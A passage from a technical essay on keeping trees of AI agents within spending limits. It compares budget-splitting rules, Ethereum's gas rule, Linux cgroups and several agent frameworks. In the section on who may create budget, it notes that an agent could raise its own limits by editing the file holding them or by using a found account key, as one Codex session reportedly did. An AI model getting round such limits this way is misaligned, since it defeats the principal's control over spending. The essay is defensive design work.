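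New budgets are dangerous when the planner can issue an unlimited number of them. If the principal issues them and caps their number, the total is finite. In the market study, the principal could approve $10 for the planner and up to four grants of $50, so the tree could spend at most $210. With the second sub-agent stuck in its loop, the study would cost $130, and the other three sub-agents would finish.

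The total is the same as a budget of $210 divided in advance, but new grants let the principal decide later. It can approve the first $10, read the planner's proposal, and then grant money for each job or refuse the expensive one. With a single root budget, it has to choose the total before anyone has looked at the work. However, new grants make the sub-agents wait for an answer, and a person who gets forty such requests a day may stop reading them.

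The principal can also issue grants through a standing rule, such as $5 for every customer complaint. Total spending then rises with the number of complaints, as the principal intended. The software should count only complaints from customers, because an agent that can open a complaint itself can also grant itself $5.

### Where a copied ceiling is enough

A copied ceiling is the easiest limit to enforce, because the software can check each agent without knowing what the others are doing. Some systems pass signed credentials from agent to agent that carry such ceilings. Copying works well for limits that don't get used up, such as a deadline or a maximum price per purchase. For example, a $100 limit per purchase means the same for four sub-agents as for one.

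A copied ceiling on money keeps spending within the overall budget only if the sub-agents run one at a time and the software deducts each one's spending before launching the next. In the market study, the ceilings would then be $90, $80, $70 and $55, and all four sub-agents would finish. If they run in parallel, each copies the same $90 ceiling, which is how the total reaches $370.

### Ethereum's rule for nested calls

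Ethereum, a blockchain whose users pay to run shared programs called contracts, has passed budgets down one call at a time since 2015. It measures the work in units of *gas*, and the sender of a transaction sets the most gas it may use. A contract can call another contract, which can call a third, and each caller waits for the contract it called to finish.

Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, limited how much gas a caller can pass on. If it has N units left after paying for the call itself, the called contract can get at most

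N − ⌊N / 64⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A caller with 64,000 units left can pass on 63,000 and keeps 1,000. If it asks to pass on more, the call goes ahead with the maximum, whereas before the change it could fail. The specification published by Ethereum lets the caller pass on less, and any gas that the called contract doesn't use goes back to the caller.

Under the specification, when a call also transfers currency, the called contract gets 2,300 units of gas on top of what the caller passed on. The transfer uses 9,000 units of the caller's gas, so the two contracts together have less than before, even though the extra 2,300 units look like a new grant.

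The same rule would work for the market study if the sub-agents ran in sequence. The first could draw on $88.59 of the remaining $90. It would use $10 and return the rest, and the next three could draw on $78.75, $68.91 and $54.14. All four would finish without anyone forecasting costs. If the second got stuck in a loop, it would use up its $78.75 and leave the planner with $1.25, which might pay for a report of the failure but not for the remaining jobs. The rule fails if the planner launches all four at once, because the first sub-agent would take $88.59 and the second could have at most $1.38.

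Buterin wanted to limit how deeply contracts could nest their calls. Ethereum had a fixed limit of about 1,024 levels, and an attacker could nest calls almost to that depth so that another contract's next call would fail. Under the new rule, gas runs out after about 340 levels, though the depth depends on the starting amount. MegaETH, a network with much higher gas limits, lets callers pass on only 98% of their gas, because Ethereum's larger fraction left enough gas deep in the nesting to make the attack possible again.

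For agents, the fraction would be a poor depth limit. With a $100 budget and a cost of five cents per launch, it would allow a chain of about 220 sub-agents, each launched by the one before. A designer who borrows Ethereum's rule should also set a depth limit.

### Divided budgets hold the total but strand money

When a planner divides its budget, it deducts each sub-agent's share from its own balance at launch, so total spending stays within the original budget even if the sub-agents work without communicating. Division is therefore the natural choice for sub-agents on separate machines, because one that loses contact with the rest can safely keep spending only if it already has its own share.

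Ye and Tan tested division on 50 research topics, each handled by three agents, and the shares never added up to more than the total budget. But in one run, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it. Division limits how much the planner hands out, but an agent can still overspend its share on its last model call, because the software receives the call's token count only when the call ends. Ye and Tan compared their agents with agents that had no limits, so the experiment doesn't show whether division works better than a shared pool.

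The usual problem with dividing a budget is that money is left with sub-agents that don't need it. If the market study used equal shares and no sub-agent returned unspent money, it would stop after spending $67.50. Three sub-agents would have finished with a total of $32.50 left over, while the fourth would have run out halfway through its job. In Ye and Tan's design, unused money goes back to a common reserve when an agent finishes. That would let the fourth sub-agent continue, but it might have to wait for the slowest of the other three to finish.

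Better cost forecasts also help. If the planner had known the four costs and divided the $90 in proportion, the shares would have been about $11.25, $11.25, $16.88 and $50.63, and no sub-agent would have needed to return any of its budget.

Stranding gets worse as a tree gets deeper. Ye and Tan typically hold back 10–15% of a budget for coordination and unexpected costs. If a planner did this at each of three levels, only 61–73% of the original budget would reach the lowest agents before any reserve was released. Even with no reserve, splitting $90 five ways at each level would leave each of the lowest agents with 72 cents, which may not pay for a single long model call.

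When a program loses track of a share of the budget, the failure is at least safe for the principal because, as Khan points out, the tree of agents can only underspend.

### Shared pools waste nothing but protect nobody

A shared pool doesn't require forecasts of what each sub-agent will spend, and no money is left with a sub-agent that doesn't need it. In the market study, the fourth sub-agent can spend $45 because its siblings need only $35, and neither the planner nor the principal has to move money between them. The principal also has only one balance to watch.

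But a shared pool goes to whichever sub-agents spend it first. In the example with the loop, the four sub-agents spent at the same rate, and only the fourth ran out. If the looping sub-agent spent ten times as fast as the others, the pool would be empty before any of the other three had spent $7, and none of them would finish. This can easily happen, because an agent that repeats a failing call may do little else between charges.

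Pools can also make it hard to see who paid for what. *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate gas budget for storing new data on Ethereum. A caller would pass this whole reserve to the contract it calls and get back what remained. Some services combine several users' operations in one transaction, so those users would share the reserve. Silva and colleagues warn that a refund from one user's operation could then pay for another's storage, and that the usual way of metering an operation, comparing the gas left before and after, would not show this. They suggest that these services record storage charges and refunds explicitly.

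A pool for agents needs the same kind of record. If a supplier refunds $20 to the pool, another sub-agent can spend it, and the balance alone won't show that this sub-agent spent more than its job should have cost.

Sharing is less risky when the resource refills. Linux administrators can place running programs in nested *control groups* and decide how much processor time, memory and other resources each group gets. One method, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, gives every group a weight. Each active group gets a fraction of the resource equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all active groups. An agent system could share a limit of 100 requests a minute this way. Four sub-agents with equal weights would get 25 requests each, and when two had finished, the others would get 50 each. A sub-agent stuck in a loop would slow its siblings down, but it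 couldn't use up their requests for the next minute.

### Nested caps and what Linux allows

With nested caps, a purchase goes through only if there is room at every level, from the sub-agent's own cap up to the pool. The caps can add up to more than the pool, as when four sub-agents have caps of $50 each and the pool holds $90. The Linux kernel documentation explains why this is safe by distinguishing limits from allocations. A *limit* is the most that a group may use, and the limits of several child groups can add up to more than their parent has. An *allocation* reserves part of a finite resource for one group, and the child groups' allocations together may never exceed what the parent has. Linux can therefore accept any combination of limits but has to reject some combinations of allocations. Overcommitted limits do no harm because the parent's own restrictions still apply to everything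 below it, whereas copied ceilings have no shared restriction above them.

A designer can lower the caps to make the system behave more like a divided budget, or raise them to make it behave more like a pool. In the market study, four caps of $22.50 would work like equal division, except that the planner could raise a cap without first collecting money from anyone. Four caps of $90 would work like a plain pool.

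A $50 cap on each sub-agent stops a fast loop with $40 left in the pool. If the looping sub-agent has the $45 job, that $40 covers the other three. If it has one of the $10 jobs, the $40 covers the other $10 job and the $15 job but leaves only $15 for the $45 data purchase. A single cap for every sub-agent has to be high enough for the biggest job, so it is too high for the small ones. Caps of $15, $15, $20 and $50 would let any two sub-agents waste money up to their caps while the other two finished, but setting them requires some idea of which job is the biggest.

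The most likely mistake with nested caps is to treat a cap as a guaranteed amount. The shared pool may run out when a sub-agent with a $50 cap has spent only $15. If a job must not run short, the planner also needs to reserve money for it. Linux has a similar setting, called a *protection*, which reserves some of a resource for one group of processes. Linux can honour it by reclaiming memory from other groups, but an agent system can't reclaim money that siblings have already spent. To guarantee a job $45, it would have to keep that amount out of the siblings' reach from the start.

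The planner's budget also needs protection, because the planner has to combine the results at the end. With some exceptions, Linux does not let a group divide resources among child groups while the parent group has running programs of its own. This keeps the child groups from competing with the parent's programs. Similarly, a planner can have its own account alongside those of its sub-agents. In the market study, $5 in that account would pay for a short final report even if the sub-agents spent everything in the pool.

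### Who may create budget

The totals so far hold only if no agent can add money to the tree. A planner must be able to divide a budget, because that is part of splitting a task. If it can also create budget, the root limit no longer caps total spending under any of the five rules.

Established systems separate the power to distribute a budget from the power to increase it. On Ethereum, a contract can pass gas on or return it, but new gas enters only when somebody sends and pays for another transaction. In Linux, a user who controls a group can create groups inside it and distribute its resources among them. That user should not be able to write to the files that set the group's own limits, because those files control how the parent's resources are divided.

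Ye and Tan let planner agents write contracts for their sub-agents, but the resources in those contracts must fit within the planner's own contract. In Khan's software library, only code on a list kept by the operator can create a budget, and a program that tries to create one anywhere else won't compile.

A list or a settings file protects the budget only if the agents can't edit it. A coding agent that can change the file containing its sub-agents' limits can create budget, even if it wasn't designed to. So can an agent that finds a key to a paid account, as the Codex session with the $812 bill did. A designer should check what the agents can write to and which credentials they can read, as well as which functions they can call.

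If the software counts the grants, a principal can let a planner issue them without giving up control. For example, a planner that can issue up to four $50 grants is in effect dividing $200 that the principal has already approved.

Software can also create budget by accident. Zhu and Wang describe two branches of a task asking the same specialist for help. If both pass on a claim to the same $90 and the specialist adds the claims, it appears to have $180. A refund can have the same effect if the original payment later goes through.

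Converting one resource into another can also weaken a limit. If a planner could exchange spare dollars for more writes to a live system, the limit on writes would depend on how much money was left. Zhu and Wang's design forbids such exchanges unless somebody authorises them separately.

### Matching the rule to the work

One tree can use different rules for different resources. Under *EIP-8037*, Ethereum would keep its one-64th rule for ordinary gas but pass on the storage reserve in full. The market study could use nested caps for money and weighted sharing for requests per minute. If its sub-agents also had to update a customer database, the planner could divide the permitted writes exactly among them.

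For irreversible actions, the default matters as much as the rule for assigning budgets. In Linux, a group without a configured limit has no limit of its own, while a group without a configured allocation gets nothing. Giving nothing by default is safer for payments or writes to a live system, because a sub-agent that somebody forgot to configure can't take these actions. Dividing the budget also stops one faulty sub-agent from using up every write, which a shared pool would allow.

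If the sub-agents run on separate machines and their costs are hard to predict, large shares leave money unused with some of them, and they may be unable to reach a shared pool. The planner can then start with small shares and add to them while the connection lasts.

| Condition | Rule | What to set |
|---|---|---|
| The planner can predict what each part will cost | Divided budget | Shares in proportion to the expected costs |
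| Costs are uncertain and sub-agents run one at a time | Shared pool | Money held back for the planner, and a depth limit |
| Costs are uncertain and sub-agents run in parallel | Nested caps | A cap to fit each job, and a reserve for any job that must finish |
| Costs are uncertain and one failure must not affect the other jobs | New grants from the principal | The size and number of grants, and a total the principal accepts |
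| Actions may be irreversible | Divided budget | A small number of actions for each sub-agent, with zero as the default |
| Sub-agents run on separate machines that may lose contact | Divided budget | Small shares, with top-ups while the connection lasts |
| The resource refills, like requests per minute | Shared pool | A weight for each sub-agent |
| The limit doesn't get used up, like a maximum price per purchase | Copied ceiling | The parent's limit or a lower one |

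## What agent frameworks do when a sub-agent is launched

A designer who has chosen a budget rule still has to check that the software follows it. A setting called "budget" or "limit" may cover the whole tree of agents or give each sub-agent the full amount again, and you can't tell which from the name. In at least one framework, adding a limit to a sub-agent raises the total the tree can use.

### How to test a framework

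Good documentation states whether a sub-agent's usage counts toward its parent's limit. If the documentation omits this, a small experiment can help settle it. In the experiment, a planner with a $1 limit launches two sub-agents at once, each with a job that costs about 60 cents. If the whole run stops at about $1, the agents share one balance. If both sub-agents finish, either each has its own limit or the software doesn't limit sub-agents at all.

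The jobs should have many small steps, because software that checks the balance only between steps could let two 60-cent steps through a one-dollar limit. The total should come from the provider's billing page, since a framework that doesn't count sub-agents' spending toward its limit may also omit it from its own report. Resuming the session afterwards would also show whether another dollar has become available.

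### Seven frameworks compared

Anthropic, OpenClaw and Pydantic, which makes Pydantic AI, document the limits in their own frameworks. Vaughan describes Codex's token budget as of September 2026, and OpenAI gave Codex's default launch limits in May. The entries for LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) come from a January 2026 survey by Ye and Tan, which lists the kinds of limit each framework has but doesn't cover how they apply to sub-agents.

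| Framework | What the limits count | Does a sub-agent's use count toward the parent's limit? | Default launch limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK, with Claude Code v2.1.219 or later | Estimated dollars, if the developer sets a limit | Yes | 3 levels, 20 running at once | Hard: launches fail, background sub-agents stop and the call ends |
| Codex, May to September 2026 | Weighted tokens, if the developer sets a limit | Yes | 1 level, 6 open at once | Hard, with a delay: each agent finishes its current response and then stops |
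| OpenClaw, October 2026 | Levels, active sub-agents and running time | No shared total for tokens or money | 5 levels, 5 active per agent | Hard for depth: agents at the fifth level have no tool for launching others |
| Pydantic AI Harness, 0.x releases | Requests and tokens | Yes, unless the sub-agent has a usage limit of its own | None beyond the agents the developer defines | A shared limit stops the run; a sub-agent's own limit only sends its parent a message |
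| LangGraph, January 2026 | Iterations, time and request rate; tokens in part | No rule found | Not surveyed | Not surveyed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK and Google's ADK, January 2026 | Iterations, time and tokens; request rate in part | No rule found | Not surveyed | Not surveyed |

LangGraph users have a particular reason to test whether nested agents share one step limit. The framework builds agents as graphs of steps, and a graph used as a step in another graph is called a subgraph. With a limit of ten, a parent that calls a subgraph in six of its steps could take 70 steps in total if the count restarts in each subgraph, but would stop at ten if the count is shared. To check, a developer can set the limit to ten and call a six-step subgraph twice. The run will stop during the second call if the count is shared, and both calls will finish if it restarts.

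A step limit may also be unsuitable because a single count of steps can't cap tool calls, sub-agent launches and depth separately. On LangChain's forum, valtahomes asked for hard limits on all three in DeepAgents, one of the company's agent packages, in the post *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?*

### A limit on the whole tree: the Claude Agent SDK

The Claude Agent SDK lets developers run Claude Code's agent inside their own programs. The agent and its sub-agents share one budget, set by the `maxBudgetUsd` option, and there is no limit unless the developer sets one. In an example from Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, an agent checks every service in a codebase for one kind of error. The developer allows one level of sub-agents, at most five running at once, and $5 in total.

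Suppose the planner spends 50 cents and launches five sub-agents, which together spend another $4.40. The total is now $4.90, and all the agents continue. Two more responses, at eight cents each, bring the total to $5.06. Claude Code then refuses further launches, stops the sub-agents still running in the background, and ends the call with an error that reports the $5.06.

Because the sub-agents share one budget, a stuck sub-agent can use up all the money, and the call may end before the planner has merged the results. A sub-agent's definition has no field for a dollar limit.

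It does limit each sub-agent's turns, though, and a developer can use that limit as a rough cap on spending. If a turn costs at most five cents, a limit of 30 turns holds each sub-agent to about $1.50. A sub-agent that reaches the limit returns its partial work, and its siblings continue. The planner can resume it for more turns, but those turns still draw on the same $5. This comes close to nested caps, although the conversion from turns to dollars becomes less accurate as a sub-agent's history grows and each turn costs more.

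"The whole tree" here means the agents in one call to the SDK. According to Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*, money a session spent before it was resumed doesn't count against the new call's limit. If the first call spends $4 and the developer resumes the session with a $5 limit, the second call can spend another $5. Since version 2.1.277, the reported total includes the earlier spending, so the developer would see about $9 even though the limit had worked as documented.

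The `/clear` command, which starts a new conversation, also restarts the budget. If an application with a $5 budget handled ten customers' requests in one long call and sent `/clear` between them, it would have $5 for each customer, or $50 in total. This could be what the principal wants, but the setting doesn't show that the $5 applies to each customer separately.

According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the limit has blocked launches and stopped background sub-agents only since version 2.1.217. The software estimates the dollar figures from a price list shipped with it, so they can be wrong after a price change or for a model the list doesn't include.

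### A limit that restarts: Pydantic AI

Pydantic AI Harness, an add-on to the Pydantic AI framework, also passes the parent's usage count to every sub-agent by default, so a limit on the first agent covers the whole tree of agents below it. A developer can instead give a sub-agent its own limit, but then its usage no longer counts toward the parent's.

In Pydantic's example, a planner has two sub-agents. One tries to reproduce a bug and may make 35 model requests. The other looks for relevant documentation and may make 18. The planner can launch the first once and the second twice. Suppose the planner itself has a limit of 40 requests. Before the developer added the two smaller limits, 40 was the most that all the agents could make together. Afterwards, the most is

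40 + 35 + (2 × 18) = 111

The developer may have wanted to stop one sub-agent from using too many of the 40 requests, but the change gave the tree 71 more. Pydantic's explanation of the setting describes this trade-off, though someone who reads only the code would probably mistake the setting for a nested cap.

The launch limits keep the total finite, but the launch count also restarts each time the parent runs. If the documentation sub-agent could call a translator up to three times per run, its two runs could lead to six translations.

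When a sub-agent reaches its own limit, the planner receives a message and can carry on with the rest of the work. But when the tree of agents reaches a shared limit, the whole run stops, even if the developer has set the framework to contain sub-agents' errors. If launches are capped, the sub-agent's soft limit amounts to a fixed number of new grants, which the developer has to add to the total that the principal approves.

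The time limit and the limit on launches restrain a sub-agent without taking it out of the shared count. In the example, the bug sub-agent could keep its ten-minute limit and its single launch, and its requests would still count toward the planner's 40.

The default is the opposite when developers connect agents by hand. Pydantic's *Multi-agent Applications* tells them to pass the parent's usage count to the other agent with `usage=ctx.usage`; otherwise, the other agent's use doesn't count toward the parent's total. Even if they pass it, the total omits that use when the program runs under Temporal, a system that keeps long jobs going through crashes. So whether Pydantic's framework counts a sub-agent's use toward the parent's total depends on how the developer launches the sub-agent and where the program runs.

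A request limit can also miss some requests that providers receive. Pydantic counts the responses that enter a run's history, so when the software has to try more than one model, the count can be lower than the number of requests sent.

### What Codex's token budget counts

Codex has had a shared token budget since version 0.142.0, released on 22 June 2026. The limit isn't a plain number of tokens, however. Under the default weights that Vaughan gives, each response costs

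1.0 × tokens written + 0.1 × tokens read

An agent that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 5,000 in one response therefore uses 25,000 of the budget. A limit of 500,000 would cover 20 such responses, or 4.1 million tokens read and written. Providers charge more for writing than for reading, so the weighting makes sense, but a principal who approved "500,000 tokens" may not expect it.

The weights matter most when sub-agents start with long histories. In a run like the overnight one with 360 sub-agents, 72 million tokens of copied history would count as 7.2 million. They might count as far fewer, because in the June 2026 pull request that introduced the shared count to OpenAI's Codex project, rka-oai mentions only "non-cached input", which would leave out text the model had recently read. Developers whose agents read much more than they write can raise the weight on reading.

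As the balance falls, Codex adds a message before an agent's next request with the number of weighted tokens left, so the planner can start finishing up. As of September, Vaughan had found no command that showed users the balance.

The budget also covers only one session. Vaughan's earlier post, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, notes that a user who copies a session with `codex fork` gets a second session with its own count. Ten copies of a session with a 500,000-token limit could together use five million weighted tokens.

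### Instructions not to delegate

Codex also has delegation modes, which influence whether it launches sub-agents. In the default mode, the model receives an instruction not to launch any unless the user asks. In the "proactive" mode, it receives one allowing it to delegate when this would help. Both instructions are text that the model reads, so neither caps the number of launches.

The name of the remaining mode could mislead an administrator. In June, Vaughan listed a mode called "disabled" that prevented all delegation. In September, he called the mode "none" and said that it leaves the tools for launching sub-agents available but removes the instruction about when to use them. An administrator who chose "none" to turn delegation off would have removed the text that discouraged it. The budget setting also has different names in the two posts, so a developer who copies either should check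 that the limit takes effect.

Anthropic relies on similar text for Claude Opus 5, which delegates more readily than earlier models. Claude Code's standard instructions tell the model not to launch sub-agents unless asked. Developers who write their own instructions for an application have to add that line themselves. Anthropic recommends setting the numerical limits in either case, because the software enforces them whatever the model decides.

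Claude Code's usual limit of 20 sub-agents running at once does not apply in sessions with the "ultracode" setting on. A developer who has used that limit to calculate a spending rate would have to recalculate it for these sessions or rely on the dollar limit.

### Defaults that changed in 2026

A software update can change what a setting does even if the settings file stays the same. In early September, OpenClaw's documentation described `maxConcurrent`, which defaults to 8, as a limit on the whole program. By late October, the same default applied to each agent that launches others, and the documentation stated that nested planners don't share the first agent's slots.

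The old rule allowed at most eight sub-agents to run at once. Under the new one, the limit of five active children per agent takes effect first, so all 3,125 agents at the lowest level of a full tree could run at once. A provider's rate limits would probably slow such a tree down long before it filled. But a company that had used the setting to limit how fast it spent money would have lost that limit without editing anything.

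Claude Code has both raised and lowered its depth limit. According to claudefa.st, sub-agents couldn't launch others until version 2.1.172 on June 9, 2026, which allowed five levels. The default is now three, which reduces a full tree with five children per agent from 3,906 agents to 156. Codex also changes quickly. It went from version 0.142 in late June to 0.172, the version covered in Crosley's reference guide, by November 25. A calculation of effective authority should therefore include the version it applies to, and the $1 test is cheap enough to repeat after every update.

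### Ye and Tan's survey, and what has changed since

In January 2026, Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks: LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Google's ADK, Amazon Bedrock, LlamaIndex and smolagents. All eight could limit iterations and time. Seven fully supported token limits, and LangGraph partially supported them. Four fully supported rate limits, and the other four partially supported them. None had a rule to ensure that the budgets a planner hands out fit within its own.

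The survey is good evidence that developers had ordinary limits and no standard way to divide them, but weaker evidence about what happens to a particular limit when a planner launches a sub-agent. Its comparison has a single row for Ye and Tan's own proposal, which combines cost budgets, deadlines, success criteria and the rule for delegation, and every framework gets "none" in that row. A framework that added its sub-agents' tokens to the parent's count would still have got "none".

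Since then, limits on a whole tree have become easier to find. Codex added its shared token budget in June, and Claude Code began to stop sub-agents at the dollar limit in a version released after June 9. Docker's agent program now has a run-wide budget too. None of these products was in the survey, so they don't show that the eight frameworks have changed. All three use shared pools and don't subtract a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's balance at launch, so a developer who wants a divided budget still has to build one.

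Docker comes closest to nested caps. A developer can give an agent a named budget, and the run-wide budget applies on top of it. Two launches of the same agent share one named budget. But Docker stops the whole run when any of these budgets runs out. In the market study, a $15 cap on the looping sub-agent was supposed to save money for the $45 data purchase. Under Docker, the run would end when the loop reached $15, which would save the principal money but also stop the other three jobs.

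Docker's program keeps the counts for its limit only in memory, so restarting the server resets them, even when the conversation resumes. It also doesn't enforce the budget on work it passes to an external agent program.

### What account limits add

A limit set with OpenAI or Anthropic covers spending that a framework can miss. A framework starts a new count when a session is resumed or copied, or when a server restarts, but the model requests still go to the same account. Requests from a program that an agent has written for itself also go to that account. The provider also knows its own prices, whereas the SDK only estimates costs, and Anthropic warns developers not to use those estimates to bill customers or make financial decisions.

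Launching more sub-agents doesn't get around these limits, since their requests count toward the same account. A designer also needs to know whether a limit blocks requests or only triggers a notice, since the OpenAI customer with a $600 monthly limit received a bill for $812. According to Anthropic, when a usage limit stops a Claude Code sub-agent, Claude Code reports the failure to the planner and, if the sub-agent was running in the background, passes on its last output. The planner may be unable to do much in response, because it is subject to the same limit.

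An account limit can't enforce the budget for one task, because it applies to the combined spending of every task on the account. Suppose a company has a monthly limit of $1,000 and approves $20 for a report. If the agents writing the report started on the first day of the month, they could spend the full $1,000 before the limit stopped them. If they started on the last day, with $12 left on the account, the limit would stop them $8 short of their budget. It would also stop the company's other agents, even those within their own budgets.

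Lowering the account limit to $20 would fix the first problem, but it would also block all the other work. A separate key or prepaid account for each large task would work better, if the provider can enforce a limit on each one. The provider's limit then works as a root budget that survives a restart of the framework. It can't divide the money among sub-agents that share a key, and managing separate keys or accounts for dozens of small tasks a day would be tedious.

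A model provider's limit does not cover what agents buy from anyone else, so the limit on those purchases has to be in the payment system.

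## Dividing a parent's budget so the parts never exceed the whole

A divided budget keeps a whole tree of agents within the principal's limit if every parent follows one rule: what it spends itself, plus everything it gives its children, must not exceed its budget. The rule applies to each resource separately, because spare money can't make up for missing tool calls. If a parent has a budget B, spends s itself and gives its k children budgets of b₁ to bₖ, then

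s + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ ≤ B

It is easy to leave out the parent's own spending. When a planner hands out subcontracts, Ye and Tan require the children's budgets to fit within the parent's, but that condition alone doesn't account for this spending. A planner with $100 could spend $10 and still give away $100. The possible overspending grows in deeper trees, because each level could spend $100 on its own work and pass another $100 down. A tree with five levels below the root could then spend $600 in total.

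Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026) address the same gap in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, where they prove that their coding system stays within its budget. They start with a rule that counts only the children's budgets, which shows only that a parent and its descendants together spend no more than the parent's budget plus the parent's own spending. They then add the parent's spending to the rule to complete the proof.

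### Why the whole tree stays within the root budget

The proof starts with the agents that have no children and works upwards. If the software holds each of these agents to its budget, none spends more than its parent gave it. The parent spends s and its children spend at most b₁ + … + bₖ, so by the rule they spend at most B together. The same reasoning then works one level higher, because each child there already keeps its whole branch within its own budget. If T is what a parent and all its descendants spend, and T₁ to Tₖ are the totals for its children's branches, then

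T = s + T₁ + … + Tₖ ≤ s + b₁ + … + bₖ ≤ B

Repeating this step up to the root shows that the tree stays within the root budget, however many levels or agents it has. Suppose the root has $100, spends $10, and gives one child $50 and another $40. The first child spends $5 and gives each of its three children $15. Even if every agent spends all it has, the total is $10 + $40 + $5 + $45 = $100.

The proof holds only under certain conditions, and the software has to enforce them:

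- Each agent stays within its share. If one agent can overspend, so can every branch that contains it.
- Retries draw on what is left of the same share.
- Every action has a known maximum cost. Otherwise the software can't tell in advance which actions would break the limit.
- No share is negative.
- No two agents hold the same part of the budget.

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, reports a bug that shows why negative shares must be banned. Concordat is a software library that subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's at each handoff, and an early version accepted negative amounts. A planner with $100 could give one child −$50, which raised its own balance to $150, and then give another child all $150. The two allowances still add up to $100, but the first child can't spend less than nothing, so the planner and its children could spend $150 in total. Concordat also requires a child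 to have a limit on every resource its parent has a limit on.

Rounding can also make the parts exceed the whole. If a planner divides 20 writes to a live system among three sub-agents and rounds each share up to seven, it gives away 21. Zhu and Wang avoid fractions by counting every resource in whole units, such as cents or single actions. They also let a sub-agent with two parents combine the shares it receives, but only if the software confirms that the shares don't overlap and removes both from their previous owners in the same step.

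### How spending can break the rule when the shares obey it

Talluri and colleagues assume that each tool call has a fixed cost. If costs vary, their guarantee covers only the average. A task that costs $50 half the time and $150 the other half averages $100, but half its runs exceed a $100 budget by $50. They also give a formula for an upper limit on the chance of a large overrun. For an agent that uses their smallest preset (10,000 tokens and five iterations) and up to 6,000 tokens per step, the upper limit on the chance of using twice the budget is 33%.

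Even with fixed costs, an agent can exceed its budget if the software makes the wrong comparison. In Talluri and colleagues' published pseudocode, an agent may continue as long as none of its counters has reached its limit. An agent that has made 49 of its 50 tool calls passes this check. If the model then asks for four calls at once, the agent ends with 53. To prevent this, the software would have to add the four new calls to the count before comparing it with the limit.

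In each run of Ye and Tan's experiment on 50 research topics, a researcher, an analyst and a report writer worked in sequence with 100,000 tokens between them. The software rejects shares that add up to more than the total, but one agent still used 56,000 tokens against a share of 40,000. If the other two had used their combined share of 60,000, the run would have used 116,000.

The software checked the count after each action, so the agent must have been below 40,000 tokens before its last action, and that action must have used more than 16,000. In general, if each of n agents can exceed its share by at most m, the tree can exceed the root budget by up to n × m. Three overruns of 16,000 tokens would add 48,000. The 10–15% reserve that Ye and Tan suggest is 10,000–15,000 tokens here, which wouldn't quite cover the one overrun that happened.

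Ye and Tan also compared the quality of the reports with that of reports from agents without limits. The limited agents' scores had 26.7 times less variance, but one failed run among the unlimited agents caused most of the difference. Without that run, the variance was only 1.4 times lower.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, guarantee that spending stays within each share by reserving, before each model call, the most that call could use. The guarantee depends on the stated maximum being right. If a call exceeds its maximum, their software ends the run, and the guarantee doesn't cover that run.

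### Six limits at once

Talluri and colleagues give each agent six limits. In their worked example, a planner divides its budget among a researcher, a coder and a tester. An iteration is one turn of an agent's loop, and a handoff passes work to another agent.

| Resource | Root budget | Largest share | Middle share | Smallest share | Sum of shares | Left for the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
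| Iterations | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| Tool calls | 100 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 100 | 0 |
| Tokens | 500,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 340,000 |
| Seconds | 300 | 120 | 60 | 30 | 210 | 90 |
| Retries | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Handoffs | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

No sum exceeds the root's limit, so the plan passes the check, but it leaves the planner with no iterations or tool calls. The planner still has 340,000 tokens, but it can't take a turn to read and merge the three results. It can't launch a fourth sub-agent either, because that agent would need at least one iteration.

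The plan passes because the example adds up only the children's shares. If the planner used one iteration to split the task, the total under the full rule would be 31 and the plan would fail. In Talluri and colleagues' system, the root may not need any iterations because ordinary code builds the task graph, but a planner that is itself a language model does need them.

The simplest remedy is to give the planner its own share of the budget, as if it were another sub-agent. If it keeps 3 iterations and 10 tool calls, 27 iterations and 90 calls remain for the sub-agents, and the iterations could be split 13, 9 and 5.

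The check also covers only the listed resources. The six that Talluri and colleagues list don't include money or writes to a live system, which would need their own limits.

### Which resources add up

Adding the shares works for anything agents use up separately, such as money, tokens or tool calls, but it can give the wrong answer for other limits.

Elapsed time adds up only when agents work in sequence. Talluri and colleagues' system never runs coders and testers in parallel, because both can change files, so 210 seconds is a sensible total for their example. But the system can run several researchers at once. If four researchers each had 120 seconds, their budgets would add up to 480 seconds and exceed a 300-second limit, even though running in parallel they would all finish within 120 seconds.

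*MS-Eval* uses a better formula for parallel work, which the developers of the Kimi models introduced. The formula divides a run into stages and counts every step the planner takes, but for a group of parallel sub-agents it counts only the steps of the member that takes the most. If a planner takes two steps, launches sub-agents that take 15, 10 and 5, and then takes one step to merge their results, the total is 2 + 15 + 1 = 18 instead of 33. A designer can use the same formula to count seconds instead of steps.

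Whether a sub-agent's time limit fits within its parent's also depends on when the sub-agent starts. If a planner with a 300-second limit launches a sub-agent after 200 seconds and gives it 120, the sub-agent may finish 20 seconds late, so the software should compare the two agents' deadlines. Ye and Tan's contracts make this possible because they record a start time and a duration separately from the resources that agents consume.

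Agents' working times add up even when they work in parallel. *SwarmBench* measures a similar quantity, the sum of the delays from all model and tool calls in a run.

Some limits don't need to be divided among sub-agents. Of the six ceilings in Muruaga's design, irreversible effects and computing cost add up across sub-agents, but delegation depth and data sensitivity don't. A planner that may have three more levels of sub-agents below it can allow each child two levels, however many children it has. If the planner may read confidential files but not secret ones, every child can have the same limit.

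Data disclosure is harder to divide, because two agents can read the same thing. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway that limits how much data the agents on a task can see. It keeps one ledger for the whole tree of agents, so if a parent and its child request the same fact, the gateway counts it once. Suppose two sub-agents each need 60 customer records, and 40 are the same. Together they see 80 different records, which fits within a limit of 100, but two separate shares of 60 would exceed it. A second root task gets a separate ledger, so the limit doesn't cover what the two tasks disclose together.

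| Limit | How to combine the sub-agents' use | What to check at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Money, tokens, tool calls, irreversible actions | Add it up | The share fits within what the parent has left |
| Elapsed time | Add it up in sequence, take the longest in parallel | The sub-agent finishes before the parent's deadline |
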